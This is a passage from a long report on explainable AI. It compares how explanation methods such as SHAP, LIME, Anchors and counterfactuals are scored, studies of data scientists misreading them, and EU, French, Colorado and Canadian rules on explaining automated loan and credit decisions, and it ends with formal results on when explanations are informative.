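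Both metrics have limits. The user has to supply the "no information" value, which is easy for a pixel, where black can serve, but not for an income. Removing features one at a time also misses a reason when another would produce the same output by itself. If a model refuses anyone with either a recent default or high debts, and Bob has both, removing one changes nothing. And because the metrics apply only to feature-based explanations of single outputs, they cannot assess the executive's surrogate. Arya and colleagues call the metrics proxies and say that the gold standard is typically evaluation by people. They also write of the tree, "We by no means claim it to be perfect or complete."

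The case studies in the 2021 paper come from IBM's own staff, and they show that a method can be useful even if nobody has established that it is faithful. At one large company, experts judged the plausibility of explanations for misclassified customer complaints. They found about 80% of CEM's explanations reasonable, against 40% for an earlier method resembling LIME. At a semiconductor manufacturer, ProfWeight improved a decision tree's performance by about 13%, and engineers who acted on the tree's top features raised the number of wafers within specification by 1.3%. The engineers benefited because the tree described the factory well, whether or not it matched the network.

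The toolkit's best evidence comes from a competition run by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. FICO's evaluators gave data scientists the explanations without the model's predictions and asked them to predict the output. Their accuracy counted for 70% of the score and their speed for 30%. This tested transparency in the sense of helping people predict a system, although nobody published the scores. IBM's entry, a BRCG model with two rules of three conditions each, came first. It was 72% accurate, compared with around 74% for the most accurate model of any kind. The BRCG model was itself interpretable, so there was no complex model behind it for the explanation to misrepresent.

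### Scoring methods against the EU AI Act

IBM's tree does not rank the methods at an endpoint. A more ambitious scheme gives each method a number for each legal duty. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, rate ten methods from 1 ("not exhibited") to 5 ("fully exhibited") on seven properties, which fall into three groups:

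- Faithfulness covers whether an explanation names only features that influence the output (no false positives), leaves out only irrelevant ones (no false negatives), and gives the model's full rationale (completeness).
- Robustness covers whether similar inputs get similar explanations (stability) and whether explanations resist deliberate manipulation.
- Complexity covers whether an explanation uses few features or short rules (sparsity) and how much detail it gives.

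The legal expert among the three authors then worked out which properties each part of the Act demands. A mandatory property gets a weight $\lambda$ of 1, a preferable one 0.75 and a partly required one 0.5. For method $a$, the score on a group of properties $p$ is the weighted average

$$w_p(a)=\frac{\sum_{s}\lambda_s\,\mathrm{Score}(a,s)}{\sum_{s}\lambda_s}$$

over the required properties $s$ in that group, with each rating divided by five. The compliance score is the plain average of the group scores. A method gets zero if it explains single outputs where the law wants an account of the whole model, or the reverse, or if it works at the wrong stage.

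Article 86, which gives some affected people a right to an explanation, is a simple example of the calculation. It requires no false positives, no false negatives, stability and sparsity, and partly requires resistance to manipulation. SHAP scores 1.0 for faithfulness, 0.8 for robustness and 0.6 for complexity, an average of 0.80. The table gives ratings for six of the methods. Anchors finds a short if-then rule that nearly always preserves the prediction, RuleSHAP uses SHAP to guide how it extracts rules, and DiCE generates several different counterfactuals.

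| Method | No false positives | No false negatives | Stability | Resists manipulation | Sparsity | Article 86 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.67 |
| CEM | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.40 |

SHAP also comes first for the articles on information for deployers and human oversight (0.84) and for those on technical documentation (0.76). RuleSHAP is second for both (0.70 and 0.73). Partial dependence plots, which show how the average prediction changes with one feature, come third.

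Averaging the ratings is hard to defend as a model of legal duties. Anchors ranks second for Article 86 even though stability is mandatory and Anchors has the lowest possible rating for it. Its short rules offset that rating in the average, but a regulator who considered stability mandatory would presumably not accept brevity instead. Even a method rated "not exhibited" on everything would score 0.2, because that rating counts as 1 out of 5.

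The ratings are also less precise than two decimal places suggest. ChatGPT drafted them, and the authors then reviewed the literature and changed every one. They scored the methods relative to each other, so a 5 means only that a method did better than others on the list. They tested changes of up to 0.2 in the legal weights, which did not alter the rankings, but they did not test changes in the ratings, which matter more. If SHAP's rating for false positives fell from 5 to 4, it would lose its lead for technical documentation and tie with RuleSHAP. If CEM's rating for stability under Article 86 rose from 1 to 2, it would overtake Anchors.

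There are good reasons to doubt SHAP's top marks for faithfulness. Sovrano and colleagues give these marks to exact SHAP values and acknowledge that approximations can be less faithful, but most software computes approximations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) describes how SHAP has split into competing versions, so a single table row for SHAP covers several methods. The marks also conflict with mathematical proofs that SHAP values can be uninformative about a model's behaviour on other inputs.

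The old disagreement over whether LIME is local affects its score for technical documentation. Sovrano and colleagues give LIME zero because they treat it as purely local. They treat SHAP as both local and global because users can combine its values across many outputs, though users can do the same with LIME.

Sovrano and colleagues say that their scores do not prove legal compliance and depend on careful implementation. They present the scores as indicators of which methods are most promising, and still want to test them on real systems with lawyers and engineers. Developers will probably find the list of required properties more useful than the ranking, because they can test each property on the actual model.

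### What developers do with the tools

Choosing a good method achieves little if the developer misreads its output. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Some got SHAP charts, while others used Microsoft's InterpretML software to view a generalized additive model (GAM), an interpretable model that adds up one curve per feature.

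In a hands-on study with 11 participants, the researchers altered the data to reproduce four common faults. For one, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made predicted income spike at that age. Only four people noticed. Three spotted that two features recorded the same information about education, three questioned some arbitrary categories of working hours, and one noticed duplicate job labels. Participants found an average of one fault each, yet they rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One saw the spike at 38, could not explain it, and concluded that it "makes sense" because the chart clearly showed it.

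A survey of 197 data scientists found the same problem on a larger scale. Only 5.6% could accurately say what the score axis meant in an explanation of a single prediction, and 1.9% could do so for the global chart. About half did not understand the charts at all. Kaur and colleagues also showed some participants false explanations, with the feature names rearranged so that the least influential features appeared the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model but were about as willing to deploy it as everyone else, and few voiced suspicion.

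People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users and with less mental effort, which supports the distinction between interpretable models and post-hoc methods. However, the two groups had different models and differently designed charts, which could explain some of the difference. The survey participants saw prepared charts and could not explore the data themselves, so some of them might have caught more problems in their own work.

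More recent studies suggest that developers rarely choose methods for the reasons a classification would recommend. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Asked why they had picked a method, 52.9% cited easy implementation or good documentation, 47.1% popularity and 29.4% rigorous research. Almost a quarter said they had not known which method to choose, and 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation, a problem that a better decision tree would not fix. Most respondents still found the methods at least moderately helpful. The sample is small, and people who like these tools may have been more willing to answer. But the finding about popularity is consistent with the interviews in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), where SHAP and LIME were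 the methods experts used most.

Telling developers what an explanation should achieve may not help much either. Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, ran two experiments with 194 participants on a graduate course. Each participant spent about eight hours designing explanations for a device that screens eye images for diabetic retinopathy. The explanations were for people such as nurses and patients, and had to follow a written policy. In the first experiment, neither the policy's level of detail nor its stated purpose much affected the quality of the explanations. In the second, stricter enforcement made participants follow the policy's wording more closely, but most explanations still did not suit their intended readers. Many contained medical jargon or were written as if for other developers.

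*The Balancing Act of Policies in Developing Machine Learning Explanations* (Tjaden, 2025) gives more detail on the first experiment, which had 124 participants. Of these, 85% explained single diagnoses by using LIME or Anchors to highlight parts of the eye image, and the results often appeared meaningless to patients and medical staff. Participants also tended to claim they had met requirements when they had not. The 85% figure is weak evidence of what developers in general would do, because the course had taught those two methods, but it does suggest that people use the tool they know.

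The researchers gave participants no training in clinical communication and no designers or clinicians to work with, so a well-staffed medical company might do better. But Nahar and colleagues point out that most software projects have no specialist in explaining models to the public. They also report that patients and other end users, when asked, tend to care less about technical detail than about knowing that a model is involved, which data it uses and whether outsiders have audited it. Neither LIME nor Anchors provides that information.

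### Fact sheets for explanation methods

A fact sheet records what is known about a method instead of placing it in a tree or giving it a single score. *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) proposes a template with 36 entries under five headings. The functional entries cover the models and data a method works with and its assumptions, and the operational entries include the intended audience and the knowledge that audience needs. The usability entries include how faithful an explanation is to the model and how far it applies to similar cases. The safety entries include whether explanations are stable and whether they leak private information, and the validation entries record any tests with people or synthetic data.

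A developer choosing an explanation for Bob would learn from such a sheet about risks that IBM's tree leaves out. Counterfactuals can reveal the exact thresholds of a rule-based model, and other applicants could use those thresholds to game it. A counterfactual can also describe a kind of applicant who hardly appears in the training data, and Sokol and Flach advise investigating such a counterfactual before trusting it. They completed an example sheet for LIME, whose explanations other researchers had found unstable, and they think an earlier checklist could have prevented some of LIME's problems.

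The sheets have weaknesses that Sokol and Flach mostly acknowledge. Filling one in takes a lot of work, the information is self-reported, and some entries have to be discussed because they can't be measured. They deliberately avoided calling the template a standard, so nobody has to complete it. They also warn that a property that holds in theory can be lost in a particular implementation or with a particular data set. A bank therefore can't learn from a sheet for SHAP whether SHAP is faithful to the bank's own model, and its developers would have to measure that themselves.

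Developers would also have to understand the sheet. Kaur and colleagues gave participants a tutorial on the tool and its charts, including details of the scores, but very few could describe those scores correctly afterwards.

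## What laws and purchase contracts require

Laws on explanation are much vaguer than the schemes that score methods against them. Neither the EU's AI Act nor European data protection law mentions feature attributions or counterfactuals, but both specify who must explain, to whom, and roughly what the explanation must cover. The organisation with this duty often doesn't have the model. For example, a bank may have bought its loan model from a software company that is reselling a model another firm trained. The bank can then explain only as much as its contracts let it find out.

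### Four articles of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses such as hiring, education, policing and credit scoring. Annex I covers AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version, shows the new text. Four articles bear on explanation:

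| Article | Who explains | To whom | What | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Authorities and certification bodies | Technical documentation that demonstrates compliance | Before the system goes on the market, with later updates |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions for use, including how to interpret the output | With the system |
| 14 | Provider, mainly through the design | The deployer's staff who oversee the system | Enough to interpret outputs and override them | While the system is in use |
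| 86 | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | After the decision, if the person asks |

Article 11 does little directly for the bank or its customers, because the documentation goes to the authorities and to the bodies that certify systems. Smaller companies may use a simplified form.

Article 13 matters more to the bank because it requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The system's instructions must contain "concise, complete, correct and clear" information and, "where applicable", describe its ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A software company could argue that this last requirement doesn't apply if its product provides no such information. The bank could reply that the duty to be sufficiently transparent has no such exception.

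Even then, the two companies could disagree about what "interpret" means. To interpret a score of 410, a lending manager must at least know whether 410 is good or bad and how often the model is wrong about people with similar scores. It isn't clear that the manager also needs to know why this applicant got 410.

Article 14 comes closer to requiring explanation tools. The provider must enable the people overseeing the system to "correctly interpret" its output, "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available". Overseers must also be able to notice malfunctions, override an output and stop the system, and must stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. These requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so explanation tools are an example of what overseers may use, not a required part of every system. Under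 Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Article 86 is the only one of the four that gives anything to the applicant. A person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". Several conditions apply:

- The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure.
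- The decision must have legal effects or affect the person to a similar degree.
- The person must consider the effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse.
- No other EU law may already provide the right.

The restriction to Annex III excludes many medical uses. A device that screens eye images for disease can be high-risk because it is a medical device. The clinic using it is then entitled to instructions under Article 13, but the clinic's patients have no right under Article 86 unless Annex III also covers the use.

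The article also refers to the elements of the decision, not of the model. A bank might write that the system gave a low score, and that a staff member reviewed it and refused the loan because of the score and the applicant's existing debts. That covers the system's role and arguably the main elements of the decision. If the staff member simply followed the score, however, the applicant has learned almost nothing about the real reason. A court could reasonably decide that the main elements then include the factors that produced the score, but the text is unclear on this.

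None of the four articles explicitly requires an explanation to be faithful. The closest wording is Article 13's requirement that instructions be "correct". Instructions that describe a chart as showing why the system produced a score are incorrect if the chart shows something else. A person also cannot "correctly interpret" an output with a tool that misrepresents the model. The Act is much stricter about predictions. Article 15 requires providers to declare their systems' accuracy and the metrics used to measure it, but the Act has no comparable requirement for the accuracy of explanations.

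Technical standards may fill some of these gaps. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) expect providers to rely heavily on standards that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still drafting. Once the EU has published references to those standards, providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the law. What "sufficiently transparent" means in practice will therefore probably depend on these standards.

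### When the AI Act's duties begin

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. The amending law, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), postponed them, partly because the standards were late. Articles 11, 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 already formally applies. The amending law postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies. It therefore follows the Act's general starting date, which the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) gives as 2 August 2026.

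It probably has no practical effect yet. The rules that classify a system as high-risk are among the postponed sections, so a bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027. The transitional rule in Article 111(2) gives the bank a stronger argument. For high-risk systems already on the market before that date, the Act applies to the companies selling and using them only if the design changes significantly from then on. That date is still in the future, so no Annex III system now in use can have met this condition. No court has ruled on this reading, but it follows quite directly from the text.

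Under the same rule, if a bank starts using a new scoring system in November 2027 and the provider never significantly changes its design, the bank would not owe its applicants an explanation under Article 86 in 2028, or even in 2035. This gives companies a reason to put systems on the market early and avoid significant design changes afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes significantly.

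Enforcement of Article 86 is also weaker than that of the other three. Anyone who suspects a breach can complain to the national authority that supervises AI products. But the penalty for refusing an explanation depends mainly on national law, because the Act's list of provisions with a standard maximum fine covers the deployer's duties in Article 26 but not Article 86. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them is one of the postponed duties, so until it applies, an applicant may not know to ask for an explanation.

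### The GDPR and the dispute over a right to explanation

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A company may make such decisions only if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes them necessary, or a law authorises them. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention and contest the decision. Under Article 15(1)(h), a person who asks for their data is also entitled to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

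Neither article contains the word "explanation". It appears in Recital 71, part of the introductory text, which lists a right to obtain an explanation of the decision reached. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued before the GDPR took effect that it would create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2016 that it would not, because recitals aren't binding and legislators had removed the right from the binding articles during drafting. Wachter and her colleagues also doubted that Article 15 gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision after the fact. On their reading, a bank could comply by describing in general terms how its scoring worked.

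On the opposing side, Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025), in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI*, find an implicit right to explanation in the GDPR because people can't effectively use their right to challenge a decision without understanding it. They add that information has to be understandable to be "meaningful". Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles thought the label "right to explanation" mattered less than what the binding articles required when read in light of their purpose. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale were sceptical of such a right for another reason. They thought people harmed by an algorithm mostly want somebody to take action, and that an explanation is often a poor substitute.

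### The Dun & Bradstreet ruling

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, settled much of this argument on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, according to the court's press release, *Automatisierte Bonitätsbeurteilung* (2025). An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the GDPR by neither giving the customer meaningful information about the logic of the assessment nor adequately justifying its failure to do so. The Vienna court responsible for enforcing that decision then asked the Court of Justice what the company had to do in practice.

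The Court decided that she could require an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data to reach the result (quoted in datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). The explanation must show her which of her data the system used and enable her to follow the decision and contest it. Giving her a complex formula or an algorithm is not enough, because it is neither concise nor intelligible. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result.

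That suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017 with the GDPR in mind. It fits slightly awkwardly with the ruling's phrase "actually applied", which is the strongest wording about faithfulness in any of these European rules. The phrase seems to exclude a list of typical reasons that a company pastes into every letter, and a surrogate model that reproduces most of the scores while relying on different variables. But a counterfactual describes only how the model responds to a change in the data, and almost any internal procedure could produce that response. The Court apparently accepts an account that is true of the model's behaviour, at least where this is enough for the person to contest the decision. It did not specify how anyone should check that the account is true.

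A company can no longer refuse a customer access to information just by citing a trade secret. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, explains that a company relying on a trade secret must disclose it to the competent court or data protection authority. That body then weighs the company's interest against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see, which may not include the company's formula. An Austrian provision that generally excluded access when a trade secret was at stake was incompatible with EU law.

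The case also shows that the organisation that refuses someone is not always the one that has to explain. The phone company turned the customer away, but the dispute was about what Dun & Bradstreet had to explain to her. Arthur Cox describes the ruling as building on the earlier *SCHUFA* case, about a German credit agency, in which the Court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the company receiving the score draws strongly on it. This is sensible for the applicant because the agency has the model. It doesn't help when a bank buys a model and runs it on its own customers' data, because the bank is then the organisation responsible under the GDPR and may know very little about how the model works.

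Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right to an explanation, so a fully automated refusal mostly falls under the GDPR. Article 86 matters when a person makes the decision with a system's help. Until it takes practical effect, a bank whose staff genuinely consider each refusal may owe the applicant no explanation of the model under either law.

### More specific duties in France, Colorado and Canada

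Some laws set more precise duties. A 2016 French law requires a public body that uses an algorithm in a decision about someone to disclose, on request, how and how much the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, and what operations it carried out. The body must also disclose the algorithm's parameters and, where appropriate, their weighting in that person's case. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the law also covers algorithms that only assist an official.

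The duty to disclose weightings is easy to meet for a points system, such as one that allocates housing by adding up points for income and family size. The duty is close to meaningless for a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to income. An official would have to supply something like SHAP values instead, which are not the algorithm's parameters.

Colorado tried to regulate private companies in a similar way. Its 2024 AI act, SB 24-205, required deployers to give a person the principal reasons for an adverse decision in areas such as lending, housing and employment. They also had to state how and to what degree the AI system contributed to the decision, what type of data it processed, and where the data came from. The person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review if technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act to June 2026 and then took up another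 bill on the subject, SB 26-189. The phrase "principal reasons" resembles the wording of the US rules on refusing credit. It fits a feature attribution better than a counterfactual, because the reasons for a refusal aren't always things the applicant could change.

Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, which supervises banks and insurers, published the final version of its Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. The guideline covers AI models, including those bought from vendors, and explainability is one of the things institutions have to manage in proportion to the risk. It gives applicants nothing directly, but institutions answer to their supervisor, whose staff can ask follow-up questions and demand documents. An evasive explanation is therefore harder to get away with than it would be in a letter to a refused customer.

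### What the AI Act requires between companies

Suppose the software company that supplies the bank did not train its own model. It sends each application to a larger developer's model through an API, an online interface between programs, and sells the resulting score under its own name. The company is the provider of a high-risk system, so it must comply with Articles 11, 13 and 14 even though it has no access to the model's internals.

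Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that puts its name on a high-risk system already on the market becomes the system's provider, although a contract can allocate the obligations differently. A company also becomes the provider if it turns a system that was not high-risk into one that is, for example by using a general text-analysis product to score loan applicants. In both cases, the original provider must supply enough documentation to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing and validation.

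However, the original provider owes the new provider no documentation or cooperation if it has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A reseller that ignores such a term takes on all of a provider's duties but has no right to the help it would need to fulfil them. A bank should therefore ask to see the developer's terms of use before it signs with the reseller.

The other rule covers components. When a company builds a high-risk system around somebody else's model, the company and the model's supplier must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance the company needs to comply fully. This doesn't apply to free and open-source components, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council made breaches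 of both rules subject to fines, though Article 25 is among the provisions postponed to December 2027.

Neither rule mentions model weights. A developer could plausibly meet the duty to give "targeted technical access" with a test account that allows more queries than usual. The rule for finished systems also expressly preserves trade secrets and other intellectual property. A reseller that wants more access than the rules require has to negotiate for it.

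### Clauses for public buyers

Public bodies buy a lot of AI and can set conditions in their contracts. The EU has voluntary model clauses for these contracts, which are based on earlier ones from the city of Amsterdam and were updated in March 2025. The clauses go further than Article 86 on what an explanation must contain. They require the supplier to help the public body tell affected people the key factors behind a particular result (a feature attribution) and the changes to the input that would have produced a different one (a counterfactual).

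US federal purchasing rules focus on the product as a whole. An executive order of July 2025 required the language models that agencies buy to be ideologically neutral. It allowed vendors to show compliance through documents such as system prompts, specifications and evaluations, and told officials to avoid requiring model weights where practicable. Under December 2025 guidance from the White House budget office, agencies ask language-model vendors for an acceptable use policy, summary documents such as model cards, guidance for users, and a way to report bad outputs. A reseller can meet most of these requirements by forwarding the developer's documents, but those documents don't explain why the system produced a particular output.

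In October 2026, Günther and colleagues proposed that providers attach an explanation card that lists which conclusions an explanation supports and which it doesn't. They suggest that a deployer could use the cards it receives under Article 13 to write the explanations it must provide under Article 86.

### What a reseller can promise

Whether a supplier can keep such promises depends on its access to the model. Model-agnostic methods only require querying the model. LORE, for example, which Prajescu and Confalonieri describe, uses inputs and outputs to produce a rule for a decision and other rules for changes that would reverse it. Other methods need the model's weights or training data.

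| Methods | Queries | Weights or structure | Data | Who can normally run them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, LORE | Many | No | Little or none | Developer and reseller; the deployer if it can submit altered inputs |
| General version of SHAP | Many | No | A sample to stand in for unknown values | The same, though each may use a different sample |
| Counterfactual search | Many | No | Enough to know how much each feature typically varies | The same |
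| Surrogate model | Very many | No | Enough to generate typical inputs | Developer; the reseller if its licence allows |
| TreeSHAP, gradients, Integrated Gradients | Some | Yes | A sample or neutral input for some methods | Developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Some | Yes, with internal activity | Example inputs | Developer, or anyone if the weights are public |
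| Similar training cases | Few | Sometimes | The training data | Developer |
| Interpretable model | None | Yes | None | Anyone who receives the model |

The reseller is best placed to promise counterfactuals because it can search for a changed application that the model would approve, then submit that application to confirm the result. The bank can repeat the check if it has query access. The contract should still require realistic suggestions, which rules out telling an applicant to be younger. It should also identify the version of the model, because a counterfactual that was true when the bank sent it can become false if the developer replaces the model before the applicant has made the suggested change, such as saving more money.

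A clause on key factors is hard to enforce. The reseller can run LIME or SHAP through the API if the API returns a numerical score and the developer permits enough queries. But SHAP's results depend on the sample of people it uses for comparison. The developer might use its training data, the reseller its clients' applicants, and the bank its own customers. The bank should therefore specify the method, the sample and the number of queries. Otherwise, the reseller could deliver almost any plausible list of factors and claim to have complied.

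Training a surrogate raises a licensing problem because it is technically similar to copying the developer's model, and many commercial developers prohibit customers from using outputs to build competing models. A reseller should get the developer's explicit permission before promising the bank a surrogate.

Some promises depend entirely on the developer:

- **An account of the training data or the model's design.** The reseller can pass on what Article 25 or its own contract entitles it to, but it can't verify any of it with queries.
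- **An explanation based on the model's internals.** This requires the weights, or a developer willing to run the method and send the results.
- **Notice of changes to the model.** The reseller can promise the bank no more warning than the developer has promised the reseller.
- **Disclosure to a court or regulator.** After the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, a bank that relies on a trade secret must hand the secret to the authority, and it may not have it. Each contract in the chain needs a term obliging the supplier to provide the information, confidentially if necessary.

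A bank might also ask for a guarantee that every explanation is faithful. A reseller that can only query the model can't honestly guarantee that explanations reflect the model's internal reasoning. It can agree to a narrower clause, for example that a surrogate will match the model at some minimum rate on applications from the bank's own customers, and the bank can test whether the reseller has met it. Alternatively, the bank can buy an interpretable model and insist on receiving the model itself. It would then have the rules behind every decision and could explain them without anyone else's cooperation.

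## What can be proved about explanations of complex models

A bank that owns its model can compute SHAP values exactly and report them honestly, and a refused applicant may still be unable to work out what would change the decision. Suppose a loan model uses only two warning flags, one for a recent default and one for a recent change of address. The flags are independent, and half of all applicants have each one. A higher score means more risk, and the bank refuses anyone who scores 0.2 or more. It might be using either of these models:

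| Flags present | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 (refuse) | 1 (refuse) |
| One | 0 (accept) | 0.25 (refuse) |
| None | 0 (accept) | −0.5 (accept) |

Both models have an average score of 0.25, and they produce the same SHAP explanation for an applicant with both flags. Under Model A, revealing one flag raises the average from 0.25 to 0.5, and revealing the other raises it to 1. Each flag therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, and SHAP assigns it the average, 0.375. Under Model B, which is −0.5 plus 0.75 per flag, each flag adds 0.375 in either order. The bank's letter would show 0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1 whichever model it used.

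Suppose the default was a mistake and the applicant gets it removed from the record. Model A would accept the new application and Model B would refuse it. An applicant who knows that only the flags count can work out from the SHAP values that the model treats the flags alike, which rules out some models. But any model that scores $t$ with one flag and $-2t$ with none fits the same letter, and $t$ could be above or below 0.2.

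### When an explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues turn this kind of reasoning into a general definition. They start with a class of models, $\mathcal F$, that the recipient considers possible, such as all decision trees. The applicant's data are $x_0$, the real model is $f$ and the explanation is $\mathcal E(f,x_0)$. Once the applicant knows the score, the models still possible are

$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

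and once the applicant also has the explanation, they are

$$\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal F_{\text{predict}} : \mathcal E(g,x_0)=\mathcal E(f,x_0)\}$$

Some methods, including counterfactuals, allow several valid explanations of one decision. For these, $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$ contains every model for which the given explanation would be valid.

An explanation could shrink the set of possible models without being any use. A decision tree's score changes only in steps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere. An applicant who receives a gradient of zero can exclude trees that have a step at exactly $x_0$, but learns nothing about how the tree treats anybody else. Günther and colleagues therefore look at predictions for other people. They draw a random sample $S$ of $n$ people and consider every combination of scores that the models in each set could give them. The explanation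 is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which it rules out at least one combination:

$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\bigl(\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of people in the data, and $|_S$ means that only scores on the sample matter. This condition is easy to meet, because an explanation passes if it restricts the model's behaviour in even a tiny region around the applicant, as long as that region has a nonzero probability of containing other people. A method is fully uninformative for a class of models if its explanations fail for every model in the class, almost every applicant and every sample size.

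The result depends heavily on what the recipient already knows. A recipient who knows that the model is linear can recover it completely from its gradient and one score. But if the recipient knows only that the model is within some tiny distance of a linear one, the gradient at $x_0$ provides no information, because small wiggles can give the model any slope there while hardly changing its scores.

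### Gradients, SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals

Günther and colleagues proved results for four kinds of explanation. An anchor is a short rule that the applicant satisfies, such as "income below £25,000 and debts above £10,000", together with the rule's precision. Precision is the share of people satisfying the rule who get the same decision as the applicant.

| Explanation | Fully uninformative for | Informative for |
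|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions; all polynomials | Functions with a bounded gradient that changes at a limited rate; polynomials of bounded degree with bounded coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth; additive models built from such trees | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | Trees of any depth | Trees up to a fixed depth |
| Anchor with precision of 100% | – | Trees of any depth |
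| Counterfactual that may not be the closest | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions | Trees up to a fixed depth; functions whose score changes at a limited rate, if the provider also reports the counterfactual's score |
| Closest counterfactual | – | Trees of any depth; continuous or differentiable functions |

Each negative proof starts with any finite sample of people and any scores that a model in $\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}$ could give them. It then constructs a different model that gives those people the same scores and still produces the applicant's explanation. For gradients, the proof bends the model very close to $x_0$, where nobody in the sample is. Limiting how fast the slope can change prevents this, but limiting only how steep the model can be does not, because the slope can still change abruptly.

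SHAP can also be fooled, although this seems harder because it uses the model's behaviour far from the applicant. Günther and colleagues study the version that draws unknown values from the whole population. Its SHAP values depend on the model's average score and on its scores at points that share at least one exact value with the applicant. If features vary continuously, almost nobody else shares an exact value. A deep enough tree can then put each person in the sample in a separate tiny box, give them any score, and adjust other scores to keep the average unchanged, which leaves the applicant's SHAP values unchanged too. A tree of depth $K$ can do this only for a limited number of people, since it has at most $2^K$ endpoints.

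SHAP also fails for generalized additive models (GAMs), even though each SHAP value is exactly how far one feature's curve is above or below its average at the applicant's value. But if the curve can jump anywhere, knowing its height at an income of £30,000 doesn't help predict its height at £31,000.

Correlated features cause another problem. Suppose a model receives income in pounds and the same income in euros. This version of SHAP evaluates the model on people whose two incomes don't match, and a developer can change the model's scores for these impossible people without affecting any real decision. Günther and colleagues show that SHAP can then be uninformative even for simple models that give one constant score to each cell of a fixed grid. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, complete and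 stable when the developer retrains the model.

The result for anchors is the least convincing as a criticism of the method. If an anchor has 95% precision, most people would correctly conclude that a random person who satisfies the rule will probably get the same decision. The anchor still counts as uninformative because a very deep tree could treat any particular hundred people differently while the anchor keeps its 95% precision among everyone else. The definition counts only conclusions that are certain, and Günther and colleagues leave a version based on probable conclusions to future research.

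Counterfactuals raise a similar issue. The statement "you would have got the loan on £45,000" establishes the outcome for only one exact set of data, which a random sample will almost never contain. It can still reveal that a salary was recorded wrongly, but without further information the applicant can't infer that £46,000 would also be enough. If the counterfactual is the closest one, the model refuses everyone whose data is closer to the applicant's, so the outcome is known for a whole region of data. However, practical search methods don't guarantee finding the closest one.

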